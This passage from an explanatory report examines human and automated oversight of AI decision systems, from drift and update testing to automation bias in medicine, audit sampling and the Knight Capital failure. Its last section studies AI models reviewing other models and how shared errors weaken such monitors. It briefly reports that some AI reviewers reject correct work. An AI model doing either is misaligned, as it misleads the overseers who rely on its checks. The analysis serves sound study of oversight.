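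The bank can detect the second kind of drift only from results. Among 500 loans with an estimated 4 per cent risk of default, it should expect about 20 defaults, so 40 would be strong evidence that the estimates no longer hold. But those defaults may take a year or more to happen, and by then the software will have approved many more loans. The bank could respond to early signs by raising the threshold or sending more applications to clerks until the results are known. Detecting drift is much easier in a data centre, where a temperature sensor shows within minutes whether a prediction was right.

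The system itself can also change. Suppose an old model gets 970 of 1,000 test cases right and its replacement gets 980. The new model may have corrected all 30 of the old mistakes and made 20 new ones. If those 20 all concern patients on blood thinners, the new model could do more harm than the old one. The same confidence score may also correspond to a different accuracy in the new model, so the company has to recheck the old threshold and recalculate any conformal cutoff.

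How much work it takes to test a new version depends on how the system gets its facts. A company can run a new version of eye-screening software on old photographs and compare the results with the known diagnoses. Old transcripts are much less useful for testing a system that interviews patients, because they contain only answers to the old version's questions. If the new version asks about bleeding and the old one did not, nobody knows what the patient would have answered. Simulated patients predicted real conversations poorly in the study by Bean and colleagues, so a new version of such a system probably has to be tested in new conversations with people.

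Requiring a full review of every change would delay improvements and repairs. The US Food and Drug Administration instead lets makers of medical devices submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes a maker intends, how it will test them and what risks they could bring. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission, as long as the product keeps its intended use. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. A substantial modification will require a new assessment unless the maker set out the change in advance and the first assessment covered it.

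Such plans suit a company that controls its own model. A company that builds on another firm's general-purpose model can't describe changes that its supplier hasn't yet decided to make. It can keep using one version while the supplier still offers it, and test the next version before switching.

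## How well human checks work

Testing a system before each update won't find every mistake, so organisations also rely on people to catch some of the rest. People can step in at six points, each suited to different kinds of mistake.

| Check | What it catches well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits in advance | Kinds of case that someone foresaw | Mistakes inside the limits |
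| Prior approval | A visible mistake in one case, before it does harm | Mistakes the reviewer lacks the time or facts to notice |
| Period for veto | The same, if someone is watching | Anything that comes up while nobody is |
| Handling escalated cases | Cases the system finds doubtful | Mistakes the system is confident about |
| Retrospective review | Patterns across many decisions | Rare mistakes, and harm already done |
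| Stopping the system | A failure that is obvious and growing | Slow or hidden failures |

Limits work however fast a system acts because software enforces them. A bank's cap of 10,000 euros on automatic loans still applies at three in the morning, but it doesn't prevent a bad loan of 9,000 euros.

Approval and veto depend on the reviewer having both time and information. Patriot crews had about a minute but little information to check the software against, and Waymo's remote agents received more requests than they could answer during San Francisco's power cut. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) gives the usual terms *in the loop* for a person who takes an active part in each decision and *on the loop* for one who monitors the system and intervenes when necessary.

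With escalation, people see only the cases the system sends them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its cases and the other 29.6 per cent. The second system was presumably better at picking out its own mistakes.

### People and AI together

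BMJ Future Health (2026) describes a "fundamental theorem of informatics", which holds that a person and a computer together will outperform either alone. If that were generally true, requiring a person to approve a system's decisions would nearly always improve them.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The combination did much better than people alone. But on average it did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, which lets researchers combine experiments that scored people differently.)

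The losses came in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. When people and AI created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than either alone, though the difference could have been due to chance. In over 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of this evidence applies directly to prior approval.

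The result also depended on who was better at the task. One set of experiments used the same procedure and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Compared with the AI alone, people working with the AI were four percentage points less accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews and 17 points more accurate at identifying birds in images. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the software. If so, human approval works worst where the software is much better than the people checking it, which is also where an organisation has most reason to use the software.

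Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. Newer evidence doesn't support the improvement this might have suggested. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read experiments with generative AI, and had 420 papers by October 2026. People and AI together again did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations.

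Only 171 of the 1,955 results in *AutoAnalysis* include the AI working alone, and those 171 vary widely. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the human-AI teams, because they have to match whichever scored higher in an experiment, the person or the AI, and that depends partly on luck.

In medicine, the evidence on how well doctors work with AI is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. But in a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard reading by two people, and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent.

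Sánchez offers a possible explanation, which nobody has tested directly. A radiologist can quickly inspect a spot that software has marked on an image, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, cites evidence that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify.

### When the advice is wrong

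A human check has to work when the AI is wrong, but averages also include cases in which the AI was right. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

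The researchers had made up the suggestions, and real products are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. The experiment therefore shows that experts can be misled, but not how often this happens in clinics.

Software can also mislead people by failing to mark a problem. In a small study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them.

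AI errors can still mislead doctors who have been trained to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others, after statistical adjustment. That difference is an average over all six cases, so if the errors only affected the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points on average. The trial had no untrained doctors, so the course may still have helped.

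Evidence from a real clinic is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help could be told apart from notes by doctors who didn't. Attempts to tell them apart did little better than chance, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot. But the analysis doesn't show how the doctors would have responded to a bad recommendation.

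### The case against approval

An essay in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026 argued that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, putting people in or on the loop to correct the AI is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance", as quoted in Physicians Practice (2026). The essay predicts that such AI will be ready for some medical work by 2030. Some of its writers are investors who may gain if AI replaces doctors, and the essay also appears on the website of the investment firm Khosla Ventures. The American Medical Association insists that doctors must stay in the loop, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

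A human check can add more mistakes than it removes. Suppose software makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. A reviewer corrects half of them but also wrongly overturns 1 per cent of the 990 correct decisions. The reviewer removes 5 mistakes and adds about 10, so the total rises from 10 to about 15.

In general, if the software's error rate is e, and the reviewer catches a share c of the mistakes and overturns a share f of the correct decisions, the review reduces mistakes only when

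c × e > f × (1 − e).

If a system gets 10 per cent of its decisions wrong, a reviewer who catches half the mistakes can overturn up to 5.6 per cent of the correct decisions before doing more harm than good. If the system gets 1 per cent wrong, the limit is about 0.5 per cent. As systems improve, reviewers therefore have to be much more careful about overruling them.

This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they often aren't. If overturning a decision only means holding a prescription until a blood test comes back, ten unnecessary delays may be worth accepting to stop five dangerous renewals.

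Defenders of human approval can also object that the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024 cover only tasks that a person and an AI system could each do alone. The researchers accept that these tasks may not represent practical use. Most of the experiments offered a fixed set of options. A bank clerk who can phone an applicant's employer can catch mistakes in a way that such experiments rarely allow.

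This ability to bring in outside facts is probably the best reason to keep people involved. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that oversight of a narrow tool can work because the reviewer only has to judge whether its output makes sense given what else they know, without checking its calculations. If a general-purpose model does the whole analysis, the reviewer has to repeat much of the work to check it. The paper argues that an organisation therefore can't have both the full time saving and a real check.

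The remaining reply is that when a person approves a decision, someone is accountable for it. But Green objects that this person may take the blame for a mistake they had little power to prevent. Critics call this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. Someone can also be accountable without approving every case. The maker of IDx-DR, for example, accepted liability for results that no doctor approves.

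Human approval needs its own justification in each field. It is easiest to justify when reviewers have information that the software lacks, or when an unnecessary delay does little harm.

### Bainbridge's ironies and the loss of skill

When a system can act without human approval, people are left with escalated cases and emergencies, which require skills they no longer practise. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial plants. Engineers automate a job partly because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts that are too hard to automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

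Operators of automated systems get little practice, yet they have to step in when something unusual has happened and the job is at its hardest. The rest of the time, they have to watch for rare faults, and people can't keep up that kind of attention for long. Making the system more reliable worsens both problems. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training its operators.

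The best-known recent evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out growths. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after.

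A fall of six percentage points could mean missed growths, but AI may not have caused it. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the centres' total colonoscopies nearly doubled over the same period, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that doctors with some 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months and suggests that their habits may have changed instead. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find.

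A Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the AI period and 27.2 per cent after it. The inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had the AI, but the researchers found no lasting gain or loss after adjusting for differences between patients.

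The Norwegian trial is the stronger of the two because it was planned in advance and followed the same doctors through all three phases. But its results don't rule out a fall of up to about five percentage points among the experienced doctors. Loss of skill is plausible, but the colonoscopy evidence doesn't establish it.

### What a sample can find

Retrospective review often covers only a sample, such as the 5 to 10 per cent of renewals that Doctronic plans to have reviewed in its last stage. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions, each with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and someone reviews 100 of them at random. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the sample has about a 63 per cent chance of including at least one error.

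The reviewer also has to notice it. If p is the error rate, d the share of errors the reviewer notices and n the number of decisions reviewed, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ.

For 100 reviewed decisions, this gives:

| Error rate | Reviewer notices every error | Half of them | One in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 39% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

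Under the rule of three, a reviewer must check about 3/(p × d) decisions to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error, where p is the error rate and d is the share of errors the reviewer notices. A reviewer who notices every error must check about 300 decisions if the error rate is 1 per cent. If the rate is 0.1 per cent and the reviewer notices only half the errors, the number rises to about 6,000, which is six times as many decisions as the software made.

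Even a successful review corrects few mistakes if it covers only a small share of decisions. If about ten of 1,000 decisions are wrong, a random sample of 100 contains one of them on average. Reviewers can do better by choosing the riskiest cases. If five of the ten errors are among the 100 riskiest decisions, reviewers who read those 100 can catch all five. But a sample of risky cases doesn't show how common errors are overall, and it misses errors in cases that look safe, so it makes sense to pick some cases at random as well.

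### Knight Capital and stopping in time

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The software responsible wasn't AI. It divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, sets out what happened:

1. In late July, Knight installed new code on its servers. A technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work.
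2. The eighth server still had an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that told this program when an order was complete, and hadn't retested it.
3. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on the old program. When the market opened, orders sent to the eighth server therefore started the old program, which kept trading because it couldn't tell that the orders were complete.
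4. From 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades.

Knight's staff had several chances to stop the software. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails that mentioned the old program, but staff didn't usually read such messages. At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect, so technicians searched for the fault while the software kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started the old program there too.

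Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades collected, but it hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The firm accumulated about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, at a rate of roughly $2.5 million a second. An automatic limit could have acted almost at once, in less time than a person would have needed to read the screen.

The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, already required automatic limits. Brokers must have controls that block orders exceeding preset credit or capital thresholds for each customer and for the firm as a whole. The controls must also block orders that are clearly wrong in price or size or look like duplicates. Brokers must review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule and that its controls were applied too early in the process to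 catch a fault in the software that sent out the orders. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

A stop button is therefore a poor main defence against a fast failure. It is more useful against a failure that develops over hours, as long as someone has decided beforehand who may press it and on what evidence.

### Improving the checks

One measure has worked in a randomised trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT generally is, along with a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three different AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval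 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the cues together, so it doesn't show which ones helped.

In *AutoAnalysis*, teams also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways too, so the division may not be the cause. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends matching the check to the stakes, such as by requiring a person's approval only above a certain value.

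The evidence on explanations is mixed. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 one they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can increase trust without helping anyone spot a mistake. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) provides tentative evidence that people work better with AI if they learn how their decisions turned out, though a clerk who approves loans may wait a year to find out.

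*VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as something that also needs testing. A bank could test its clerks by adding 20 applications with known mistakes to their work each month. If the clerks catch only four, their approval is mostly a formality, and the right-hand column of the sampling table applies to the bank's audits.

### AI systems that review other AI systems

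Boredom doesn't affect an AI reviewer, which can check every decision, and in Anthropic's coding test one caught many more dangerous commands than people did. But an AI reviewer's approval adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the system it reviews.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same statements. If the models wrongly accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both accept the same false one is

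p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 10 per cent of false statements. If their errors are independent, ρ is 0 and both accept 1 per cent. With a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for the models' written answers, both accept 3.25 per cent, more than three times as many.

Pairing models from different families helped little. When the researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity, mixed pairs had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family. By one method of reading, mixed pairs jointly accepted 8.9 per cent of false statements, compared with 9.8 per cent for same-family pairs. By another method, mixed pairs did slightly worse. The study tested 15 open-weight models on fixed statements, so the figures could differ for a leading model that reviews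 an agent's work.

Adding more reviewers has a similar limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much independent information as two. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, which would be expected to happen less than once if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a second model may catch a smaller share of the mistakes that remain.

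Some errors that two models share can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave models opposite statements, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. The test can't detect an error if both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

AI reviewers can also be too strict. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements and found that long, elaborate explanations of how an answer was reached led some AI reviewers to reject correct work. By the arithmetic above, such a reviewer can do more harm than good even if it catches many errors.

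As with Robodebt, a second check is more useful if it uses different evidence from the first. If an applicant sends the bank a forged payslip, a second AI model that reads the same application may well accept the payslip too, but a phone call to the employer would expose the forgery.
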